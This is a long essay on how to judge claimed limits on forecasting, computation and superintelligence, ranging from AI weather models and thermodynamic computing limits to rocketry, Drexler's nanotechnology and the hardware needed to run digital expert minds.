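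The next tenfold cut in measurement error would probably extend the forecast by less. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast movements of air grow quickest and then spread to larger ones. If the first tenfold cut added 5 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even perfect measurements would add only 10 days in total. Because small errors spread in this way, known as the "butterfly effect", meteorologists have long put the limit of weather forecasting at roughly two weeks.

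Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged that figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33 days.

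The adjustments used the weather they were meant to predict, so these runs were not real forecasts. They show that starting data exist from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month, but nobody knows how to find such data in time to make a forecast. The adjustments also partly made up for faults in GraphCast. They cut its error at four days by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim put the same starting data into another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21%. In November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. The improvement was similar, so better starting data can't fully explain the success of the month-long runs.

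These models may also lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to set the two-week limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such effect in AI weather models and attributed its absence to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast movements. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Vonich and Hakim reply that their runs followed the real atmosphere, so small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. The question is still open, so two weeks is best treated as an estimate that could prove too low.

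How far ahead we can forecast also depends on what we are forecasting. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and it beat the leading physics-based forecasts on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Even if a superintelligence could tell us almost nothing about next month's storms, it could probably predict a good deal about that month's average temperature.

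### How much a mind could infer from very little

In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could infer from little data. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and a human race cleverer than ours has years to study each new piece of it. People work out that they live in a simulation, then learn about the physics of the slower-thinking beings who run it. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

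Yudkowsky claimed only that a mind would be considering relativity after three webcam frames of a falling apple, and the number of bits doesn't rule this out. One uncompressed black-and-white frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 2.5 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, though nearly all of those bits describe grass and light. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which are enough to calculate one acceleration. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The mind might therefore think of relativity, but it couldn't tell from the frames which theory was true.

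Weather forecasting offers a test of claims about how much data a task needs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data, but today's AI models use about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today and looks at what happened next. Neural networks learn general rules for how weather changes over a few hours, and they can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate was at best a limit on one method, which is a reason to be suspicious of similar figures for superintelligence. Even so, the AI weather models are poor at predicting extremes unlike anything in their records.

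The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty builds up until the future becomes "too misty to compute", and that beyond this point more computing power doesn't help (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). He inferred that there must be a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala replies that such a limit does not show that humans are anywhere near it.

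*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) bases its doubts about superintelligence on the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter to a decision. A plan that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible outcomes, and real plans depend on far more facts. No physical computer could check them all. Heylighen thinks language models handle this problem by learning from human writing what is relevant. His argument is strong against any machine designed to work like AIXI but weak against superintelligence in general, because his own account of language models gives a way around the problem.

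### How much room there is above the best humans

Sotala looked for these limits in research on human experts. People become experts only in fields with regularities to learn and quick, clear feedback. Chess masters, weather forecasters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do not. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty wherever there are few regularities to learn or no way to check a guess.

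The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured forecasting skill in a tournament with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and always answering 50% earns 0.5. After one year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. After two years the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 81% every time would earn about the same score, so a perfect forecaster could not have beaten them by much on those questions.

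There may be more room to improve how far ahead a mind can predict. Superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as other forecasters were 100 days ahead, although some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Sotala also cites an estimate that people's mental simulations hold about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. In one example, a professor simulated Poland's move to a market economy fairly accurately using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main error was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close factories. Less expert people named two variables but didn't simulate the change.

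Sotala infers from an example that a few more variables could greatly improve predictions. That is possible, but the example is also consistent with the first three variables providing most of the predictive accuracy and the next thousand adding little.

Long-range political forecasting is the hardest case. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at forecasting distant political events. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the difficulty of the task rather than to the experts. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Sotala replies that the limits of prediction depend partly on the forecaster's tools, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Better tools would not have revealed the sex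 of those eggs decades in advance, but they might help forecasters predict what follows a surprise. Tetlock thinks that even if superforecasters could not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, they could have forecast afterwards whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

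## Telling a real limit from a supposed one

Some people suppose that a powerful enough mind would escape all limits, while others mistake an obstacle that nobody has yet overcome for a law of nature. Clever and well-informed people have made both mistakes with great confidence.

### Expecting limits to dissolve

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued that everything people expect of the future depends on evolution, the large-scale laws of physics, or game theory (the mathematics of how agents with different goals interact). "None of these principles survive," he wrote. He thought superintelligent designers would overrule evolution, and game theory might no longer apply because there might be no conflicting goals, no limited resources, or only one agent. On physics, he thought a basketball in flight wasted its matter, because septillions of particles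 were together doing one simple calculation. A superintelligence would replace it with a simulated ball and have "an octillion teraflops" of computing power left over.

Yudkowsky's figure of an octillion teraflops is 10^39 arithmetic operations per second. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter was 10^40 operations per second, but one arithmetic operation takes many of his far simpler ones. A basketball weighs about 0.6 kilograms, so a computer made from one would hit the physical limit before reaching Yudkowsky's figure. The computer would still have weight, need energy and give off heat, even if the ball it simulated ignored gravity.

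His questions about game theory were better because they were about whether the theory's assumptions would still hold. If a single agent controlled everything, the theorems about rivals would still be true but would not apply to anything.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky criticised his 1997 reasoning. He had been sure that no computation could produce consciousness, so he inferred that the brain must use unknown physics, perhaps involving quantum mechanics and time loops. He now thinks he mistook his own confusion for a fact about the world. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) adds that even in 2001 he had not grasped, on a gut level, that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including the 1998 essay, as the work of a different person with the same name.

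In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler assumed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. By then life would have spread everywhere, and it would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply power, which would grow without limit as the end approached. Life could therefore carry out infinitely many computations in a finite time, which would seem endless to those living through it. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point and expected the minds there to bring back the dead as simulations.

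In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a future in which groups of galaxies lose contact with each other after roughly 100 billion years and space settles at a minimum temperature just above absolute zero. Erasing a bit would then always take some energy, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures.

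Tipler later suggested that life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating matter on a vast scale. Sandberg and colleagues doubt that anyone could change the expansion of the universe. Any change would spread no faster than light. Dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, makes up about 68% of all mass-energy, so altering it even slightly could release a destructive amount of ordinary energy. (This whole picture assumes that dark energy stays constant, which cosmologists are still testing.)

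### Ruling things out in advance

In his 1998 comment, Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the idea that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so predictions are pointless. He replied that even if technology becomes that powerful, people still don't know everything the laws allow, and they can learn more without knowing what machines anyone will build. For example, Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody will ever signal faster than light with any transmitter.

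Nielsen's other main example is that unknown quantum states can't be copied, which physicists discovered in 1982. A quantum particle can be in state 0, state 1, or an equal blend of the two, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured.

1. Suppose a machine copies particles, so that it turns a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s.
2. Quantum mechanics requires the machine to treat a blend as it treats the parts. From an equal blend of 0 and 1, it therefore produces an equal blend of "both 0" and "both 1".
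3. Anyone who measures these two particles will always get the same result from both.
4. Two true copies of the original would be independent of each other, so their results would differ half the time.
5. The machine has therefore failed to copy the blend.

The no-cloning theorem, which rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, follows from rules physicists had known since the 1920s, but they took more than fifty years to notice it. The theorem allows copying ordinary data, so a digital mind could have backups. It also allows preparing many particles in a known state, but a mind that depended on unknown quantum states could not have an exact backup.

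Nielsen admitted that limits of this sort are arguably not the most interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics. His example also gives optimists a reason for caution, because a machine that seems to break no known law may turn out to break one that nobody has worked out yet.

### Mistaking an obstacle for a law

In 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that an aircraft able to carry even one person wherever he liked would require a new metal or a new force. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. The geometry is correct, but lift grows with the square of speed, so flying 41% faster makes up the difference. A designer can also change the shape or use a better engine. The Wright brothers flew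 in December 1903.

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that it could not lift even itself into space and that the idea of reaching the Moon was unsound. Both figures were right, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind. A rocket whose exhaust moves at 3 kilometres per second must weigh about 42 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that escapes, ignoring air resistance and the extra fuel needed to counter gravity during the climb.

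A *New York Times* editorial in 1920 made a cruder mistake. It mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, on the grounds that it would have nothing to push against. Rockets push against their own exhaust. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two causes of such verdicts in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A "failure of nerve" happens when people have all the facts they need but won't accept what those facts imply, as with Bickerton. A "failure of imagination" happens when vital facts are still undiscovered and people don't allow for that. In 1835, for instance, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight.

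Clarke's examples are memorable partly because he chose verdicts of impossibility that failed. The French Academy of Sciences made two that have held up when, in 1775, it refused to examine any more perpetual-motion machines or any more attempts to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. Physicists established the conservation of energy decades later, and a proof that the construction is impossible came in 1882.

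A Lawfare article about the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compares superintelligence to aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets, which once seemed unattainable although physics permitted them. This comparison is a good reason not to call superintelligence impossible, but a poor reason to expect it, since physics also permits many things that nobody has ever built.

### Whether human-level AI is mathematically impossible

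In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever have the general intelligence of a human. Landgrebe founded an AI company and Smith is a philosopher. The paper defends a book they first published in 2022.

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. The human brain and its surroundings are complex systems. Their parts interact in changing ways, energy flows through them, and they never settle down.
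3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and approximately.
4. Computers therefore can't reproduce what the brain does.

The main support offered for the third step is the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. The example given of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence left. Similarly, machine-learning theory guarantees good results only if new cases come from the same source as the training data, which they don't in a world that keeps changing.

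This gamble is not ergodic, yet a simple model describes it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say that real complex systems are different, so their argument depends on that difference and not on ergodicity alone.

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They agree that the mind is purely physical, but answer that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure.

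Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that Landgrebe and Smith's book claims a mathematical impossibility without giving a mathematical proof. The book offers the halting problem as an example of such impossibility. Turing showed that a solution to that problem would contradict itself, whereas Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known method can fully model a complex system. They add that a sufficient advance in mathematics is impossible, but rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for this claim. Rapaport also doubts that an AI needs a perfect model, because people manage with incomplete ones.

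Simon (2023) turned this last point into a dilemma. Computer models of hurricanes are flawed, but they are the best way people have to cope with hurricanes. If using them counts as coping, an AI can cope with imperfect models too, and if it doesn't, humans can't cope either. He also distinguished between copying one particular system and making another of the same type. Nobody can predict exactly where a given storm will come ashore, but modellers can simulate storms that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an AI would have to be intelligent, but it wouldn't have to replicate a particular person's brain.

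Landgrebe and Smith's (2024) argument also depends partly on their definition of intelligence, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. He counts a living organism as intelligent when it responds to a new kind of situation suitably, suddenly and without trial and error. Most scientific discoveries would fail that test.

Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is better supported. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing in a well-known coding test and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such faults weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

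The paper also predicts that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material. Six weeks after the date on the paper, as the *Hindustan Times* reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was new, so no training data contained it. One possible reply is that mathematics is not a complex system in the paper's sense, but the atmosphere is, and AI models forecast it usefully more than a week ahead.

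### Four questions to ask of any limit

These cases suggest four questions for anyone who meets a claim that something is impossible.

1. What is the limit derived from? A theorem or a well-tested law is strong support. A record of failures is much weaker, and so is the opinion of eminent people.
2. Which assumption would have to be false for the limit to fail? Bickerton assumed that the fuel has to escape along with the load.
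3. Does the limit bind the task, or only one way of doing it? Newcomb's rule about wings applies to enlarged copies of a smaller machine.
4. How hard has anyone tried? Failures mean little if few people had the right tools. Even long effort by specialists is not a proof: the Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years before the AI refutations that the blog Computational Complexity reported in October 2026.

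| Claim | Derived from | Assumption that could be false | What it binds | Effort so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | A theorem | None for programs; for machines, that physics allows nothing stronger | The whole task | Irrelevant, given the proof |
| No machine runs for ever and does work without a source of energy | Conservation of energy | That energy is conserved everywhere | The whole task | Centuries of attempts |
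| No rocket escapes the Earth (Bickerton) | Correct energy figures | That the fuel must escape too | Lifting all the fuel | Very little by 1926 |
| No computer matches human intelligence (Landgrebe and Smith) | The lack of full models of complex systems | That intelligence requires a full model | At most, exact emulation of a brain | Decades, with rapid recent progress |

On the third question, the brain counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Evolution produced the brain without modelling it first, so making an intelligent thing does not require a full mathematical model. Their argument also applies only to computers, so even if it were sound, it would not rule out a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, which Bostrom's definition allows.

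### Waiting for a colder universe

The four questions also help assess a subtler claim. Since Landauer's limit falls in proportion to temperature, Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilisation wanting to compute as much as possible should gather resources and lie dormant until the universe cools. They offered this as a reason nobody has seen aliens.

Space is now at about 3 kelvins and will reach its lowest temperature, 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, in about 1.4 trillion years. The ratio of these temperatures gives a gain of about 10^30 in computing per unit of energy. At that rate, the Earth's mass-energy, used late enough, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could now. The paper treats 10^-8 kelvins as a more realistic working temperature, because below it most errors come from quantum effects that cooling doesn't reduce. The gain would then be about 300 million.

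The claim amounts to a limit on what a joule can do today. It is derived from sound physics, but it rests on a hidden assumption, which Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) identified in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the heat from erasing bits must go into the cold radiation that fills space, but it can go into anything that has not yet reached its maximum disorder. The resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

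Take two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 100, each of which needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits, with the waste heat going into the cooler block. The process stops when both blocks reach 250 kelvins. Their entropy has then risen by

ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.446 joules per kelvin

which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10^22 bits. The temperature of space does not appear in the calculation, so waiting a trillion years would gain nothing. The universe today is full of such differences in temperature. The supposed limit therefore binds one way of erasing bits, which is to dump the heat into space.

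Nobody can test the hypothesis by experiment, so the fourth question becomes how much expert criticism it has survived. Hanson counted at least 15 news articles about it in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, but news coverage doesn't show that experts have checked it.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would pay in one situation. Suppose a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it, leaving one store at a uniform temperature. It can still run an engine between the store and the colder sky. The number of bits this can erase is proportional to

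x − 1 − ln x

where x is the store's temperature divided by the sky's. This comes to 6.7 when x is 10 and 94 when x is 100, so a civilisation that waited for the sky to become ten times colder could erase 14 times as many bits. Even then, it could avoid waiting as long as it had spare matter to build containers, because radiation trapped in a container can serve as another store.

The correction reverses the forecast. A civilisation that wants to compute has a reason to take control of matter early and no reason to stay idle. Hanson adds that computers waste less energy when they run slowly, so aliens might think slowly but should still start at once. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model omits much of real cosmology, and they are unsure whether even the remaining reason to wait would hold in a better model.

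### Allowing for unknown physics

Physicists may be wrong about some of the laws behind these limits. But when they have replaced a well-tested theory, the new one has matched the old one's predictions wherever experiments had confirmed them, which is why engineers can still design bridges with Newton's laws. New physics is therefore more likely to matter inside black holes than in a computer at room temperature, and Landauer's limit for such a computer is much less likely to be overturned than Bekenstein's untested limit on storage.

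New physics can also add limits. Relativity introduced a maximum speed, which Newton's mechanics lacks, and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change state and rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Even if a superintelligence will discover new laws, that is no reason to think they will be less restrictive than the present ones.

In 1997 Yudkowsky used unknown physics to fill a gap in his account of consciousness. Somebody arguing for the opposite conclusion could have appealed to the same unknown law just as easily. A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying what follows if the known laws hold, then adding a separate, usually small, chance that they fail for the task in question. Anyone relying on a particular exception has to say which law fails and how that fits with existing experiments. A believer in faster-than-light signals, for example, must either accept messages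 to the past or say which part of relativity is wrong. Physicists will quite likely revise some law of nature in the next thousand years, but the revision is much less likely to be the one a particular imagined machine needs.

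## Building up from what is known to be possible

Forecasters need a lower bound on how well a mind could perform, which disproving a supposed limit does not give them. They can get one from something that already exists or from a design that uses only known science.

### What existing things prove

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is possible at that power, and any argument that rules it out is wrong. Birds were the same kind of evidence about flight, because they showed that a heavier-than-air body could fly under its own power. At 20 watts each, 50 million brains would run on one gigawatt.

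An existing example proves only that things like it are possible. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, so they were little evidence that a 300-tonne airliner could fly, and nobody learned from them how to build an engine. Likewise, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't settle whether a silicon chip could be as intelligent on the same power, or whether people could work out how to make one.

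Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a weaker case. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and some forecasters use growth rates like this to estimate how fast AI could transform the physical world. The flies prove that physical things can double that quickly, but they are weak evidence about factories, because flies grow from rotting fruit and factories need steel and chips.

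No existing mind is a superintelligence, so examples alone can't raise the floor that high. The rest has to come from designs.

### Designs that nobody can build yet

The American engineer Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for analysing devices that nobody can build yet but that known science permits. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that engineers design such devices to find out what a future manufacturing process could produce.

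The method is reliable only if its users follow strict rules, including starting from established science. Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994) excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and much better long-range weather forecasting because it would require a scientific discovery. Drexler applied a similar rule to materials in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes him as rejecting any device that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models.

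The design also needs wide margins. Suppose a beam has to hold one tonne, and we calculate that it can hold five. If the calculation could be wrong by up to a factor of two, the beam can still hold at least 2.5 tonnes. A builder might object to paying for so much spare strength, but nobody is paying for an exploratory design, so it can be wasteful.

Drexler's stated aim was to describe "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with a class of devices. The design doesn't have to be the best possible, because a better one would only raise the lower bound. Szabo stresses that such work shows what can happen, not what will.

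Rockets are the standard example of this method succeeding. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's account of the early twentieth century, when nobody could build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

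In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out which fuels would be good enough. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at v kilometres per second, each kilogram that escapes the Earth requires a launch weight of at least

e^(11.2/v) kilograms

A gunpowder rocket, whose exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, would need a launch weight of 73,000 kilograms. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen raises the exhaust speed to about 4.5 kilometres per second and cuts the launch weight to 12 kilograms. The first rocket reached space 41 years later.

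In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator. Engineers launched the first such satellite about 19 years later. Clarke expected the satellites to have living quarters for a crew, but the ones that were launched had none. He had correctly identified the minimum that satellites could do, despite being wrong about their design.

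*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* extends the term to computing. In the 1930s Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do, several years before anyone built one. From the 1980s, researchers found algorithms and ways to correct errors for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. (The article applies the same approach to the conduct of theoretical agents such as AIXI.)

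Epoch AI concedes that it chose its examples, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, to illustrate the point. A list that included failed forecasts might look much worse.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler's *Nanosystems* was the most ambitious attempt at the method, and experts still disagree about whether it succeeded. It proposed factories in which tiny machines guide reactive molecules into place. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler calculates, as an example, that a device moving parts at 10 centimetres per second, with the parts a nanometre apart, can perform about 100 million reactions per second.

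The dispute matters for forecasts about minds because of the computers such factories could make. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists among the book's claims a computer that carries out 10^16 instructions per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 simple operations per joule, and Davidson and colleagues put the ceiling at 3 × 10^19. If Drexler was right, the minimum efficiency we can expect to be possible is roughly a thousand times higher than that of existing chips.

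The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine would have to control about ten atoms at once in a space too small for that many "fingers", and that atoms would stick to the fingers. According to Rintamaki, who thinks Drexler won the argument, Drexler replied that the work needs only about three atoms in that space and that experimenters had already placed single atoms where they wanted them. Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that critics such as Smalley had attacked a machine able to build anything at all, which he had never proposed.

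Smalley said in October 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". Eleven months later he called self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle print the two remarks together in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

The physicist Richard Jones made a less dramatic but more damaging criticism. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he accepts that the proposals do not obviously break any physical law, and that machines can work at this scale, because living cells are full of them. But Drexler's machines are scaled-down gears and bearings made of diamond-like material, and Jones thinks their advocates badly underestimate how sticky surfaces are and how much molecules jostle at room temperature. Many vital parts of the design also remain "black boxes" because Drexler says what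 they must do without showing how.

Experiments have settled little. In 2003 a Japanese team working at 78 kelvins used a microscope tip to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back. As of 2024, according to Rintamaki, nobody had built even a motor this way. Few people had tried, and The New Atlantis reported that no US federal research money had gone to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006.

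A design with unspecified parts establishes a lower bound on what is possible only if those parts can be built. Because cells exist, we know that molecular machinery can do at least what they do. *Nanosystems* argues for a much higher lower bound, which is plausible but less well established than the one from Tsiolkovsky's rocket.

Even a complete design for a technology doesn't show when it will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson praised Drexler's engineering but found no argument for Drexler's assumption that the technology would arrive suddenly. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years, which left one to three centuries to go. A reader replied that this might be right if humans did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed up progress.

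### One expert in digital form

To apply the method to minds, a forecaster can start with a single digital mind that can do what a good human expert does and no more, then add only what follows from its being digital. This starting mind is an assumption, because AI abilities in late 2026 are still too uneven to match an expert's in every area.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve.

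| Advantage | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Sensors and tools that are equally fast |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Returns may diminish |
| Memory | Holding and memorising far more than a person can | Knowing what matters |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | The better computer |
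| Exact copying | More minds with the same skills and memories; backups; pauses | Variety among the copies |
| Shared experience | Learning from what other copies did | The reasons behind what they did |

Of the advantages digital minds have, copying changes the economics of expertise most. A hospital that wants a thousand surgeons has to train each of them for more than a decade, while a company with one digital expert can copy it and needs only enough computers to run the copies. But identical copies make the same mistakes, so agreement among a million of them may be no better evidence than the opinion of one. Training some copies as specialists could reduce this problem.

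Copies built alike can read each other's notes, and they can also pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. But a copy can draw the wrong lesson from another's experience if it doesn't know why the other acted as it did. For example, if one copy gives a drug only to patients who look strong, and another learns from the record without knowing this, the second may credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

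Digital form has disadvantages too. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy. Lawrence also argues that people have to build deep models of the world because they take in and give out information so slowly, and that a machine with fast connections might never need to. This argument is a reason to doubt that a digital mind will reach human level, so it has less force once a forecaster has assumed that one does.

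### From chips to experts

We can use the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence as a test, and ask how much hardware it would take to do in one year the work that 20,000 experts would do in ten.

1. Assume a company has a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model released in 2022.
2. Assume one H100 runs one expert at human speed. Epoch AI suggests a similar assumption for studies of this kind.
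3. Assume the company can trade numbers for speed. The number of copies multiplied by their speed then can't exceed a million, so it could run a million copies at human speed, or a thousand copies a thousand times faster.
4. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the experts put in 20,000 × 2,000 × 10 = 400 million hours.
5. Copies can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At human speed, 20,000 of them would put in 175 million hours, so they have to run 2.3 times faster.
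6. They need 20,000 × 2.3 = 46,000 chips, which is less than 5% of the company's supply.

The second assumption is the weakest. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. One chip could run ten minds by Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power, but a single mind would need a hundred chips by his high estimate, so the total could be anywhere from 4,600 to 4.6 million chips. If the mind is a copy of a brain, memory may be a bigger problem than speed. The brain has at least 10^14 connections, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of 1,250 chips per mind, raising the total to 57 million.

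A digital mind with a thousand times the effective compute of 2026 could match twenty thousand experts on problems that need no new experiments, if someone can build the first digital expert and its copies can divide the work as well as people do. No copy would have to be cleverer than a human. The thousandfold increase would bring even the 57 million chips down to the equivalent of 57,000, provided memory grew in proportion.

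### Hanson's emulations

The most detailed study of this kind is Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. It assumes that engineers will one day scan a human brain finely enough to reproduce it on a computer, without understanding how it thinks. The result is an emulation, or "em", which behaves as the original person would. Hanson then applies ordinary economics, physics and social science to a world full of ems.

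He expects competition to drive wages down to about the cost of running the hardware, because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply. Most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human and live in a crowded city where messages arrive quickly. The economy might double every month or so. Some copies would exist for only a few hours, to do a single task.

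Of these conclusions, copying and speed follow from the assumption that emulations exist. The fall in wages also requires competition and laws that let people copy workers freely, so it is a prediction and not part of the floor. We don't yet know how to scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Trained models have come much further than emulations, so the first human-level digital mind will probably not be an emulation. That makes Hanson's society less likely, but a human-level mind would still gain a great deal from running on a computer.

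### What speed and numbers can't supply

The philosopher Max More argued in the 1998 discussion that speeding up a mind does not give it abilities it lacks, citing Vinge's remark that a very fast dog still can't play chess. He was right, which is why the construction has to start from a human expert. Even then, a million fast copies of one expert may never reach an idea that is beyond every human mind. The floor therefore includes what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence, but not quality superintelligence.

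More also doubted that human-level AIs would quickly design much cleverer ones, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed it. This argument is weaker because the data centre in the example could run more full-time researchers than most scientific fields have ever had, though we don't know whether that would be enough.

His other objection was that fast thinkers have to wait for experiments, for money and for slower people. If a project takes W years of waiting and T years of thinking, a mind that thinks s times faster needs

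W + T/s years

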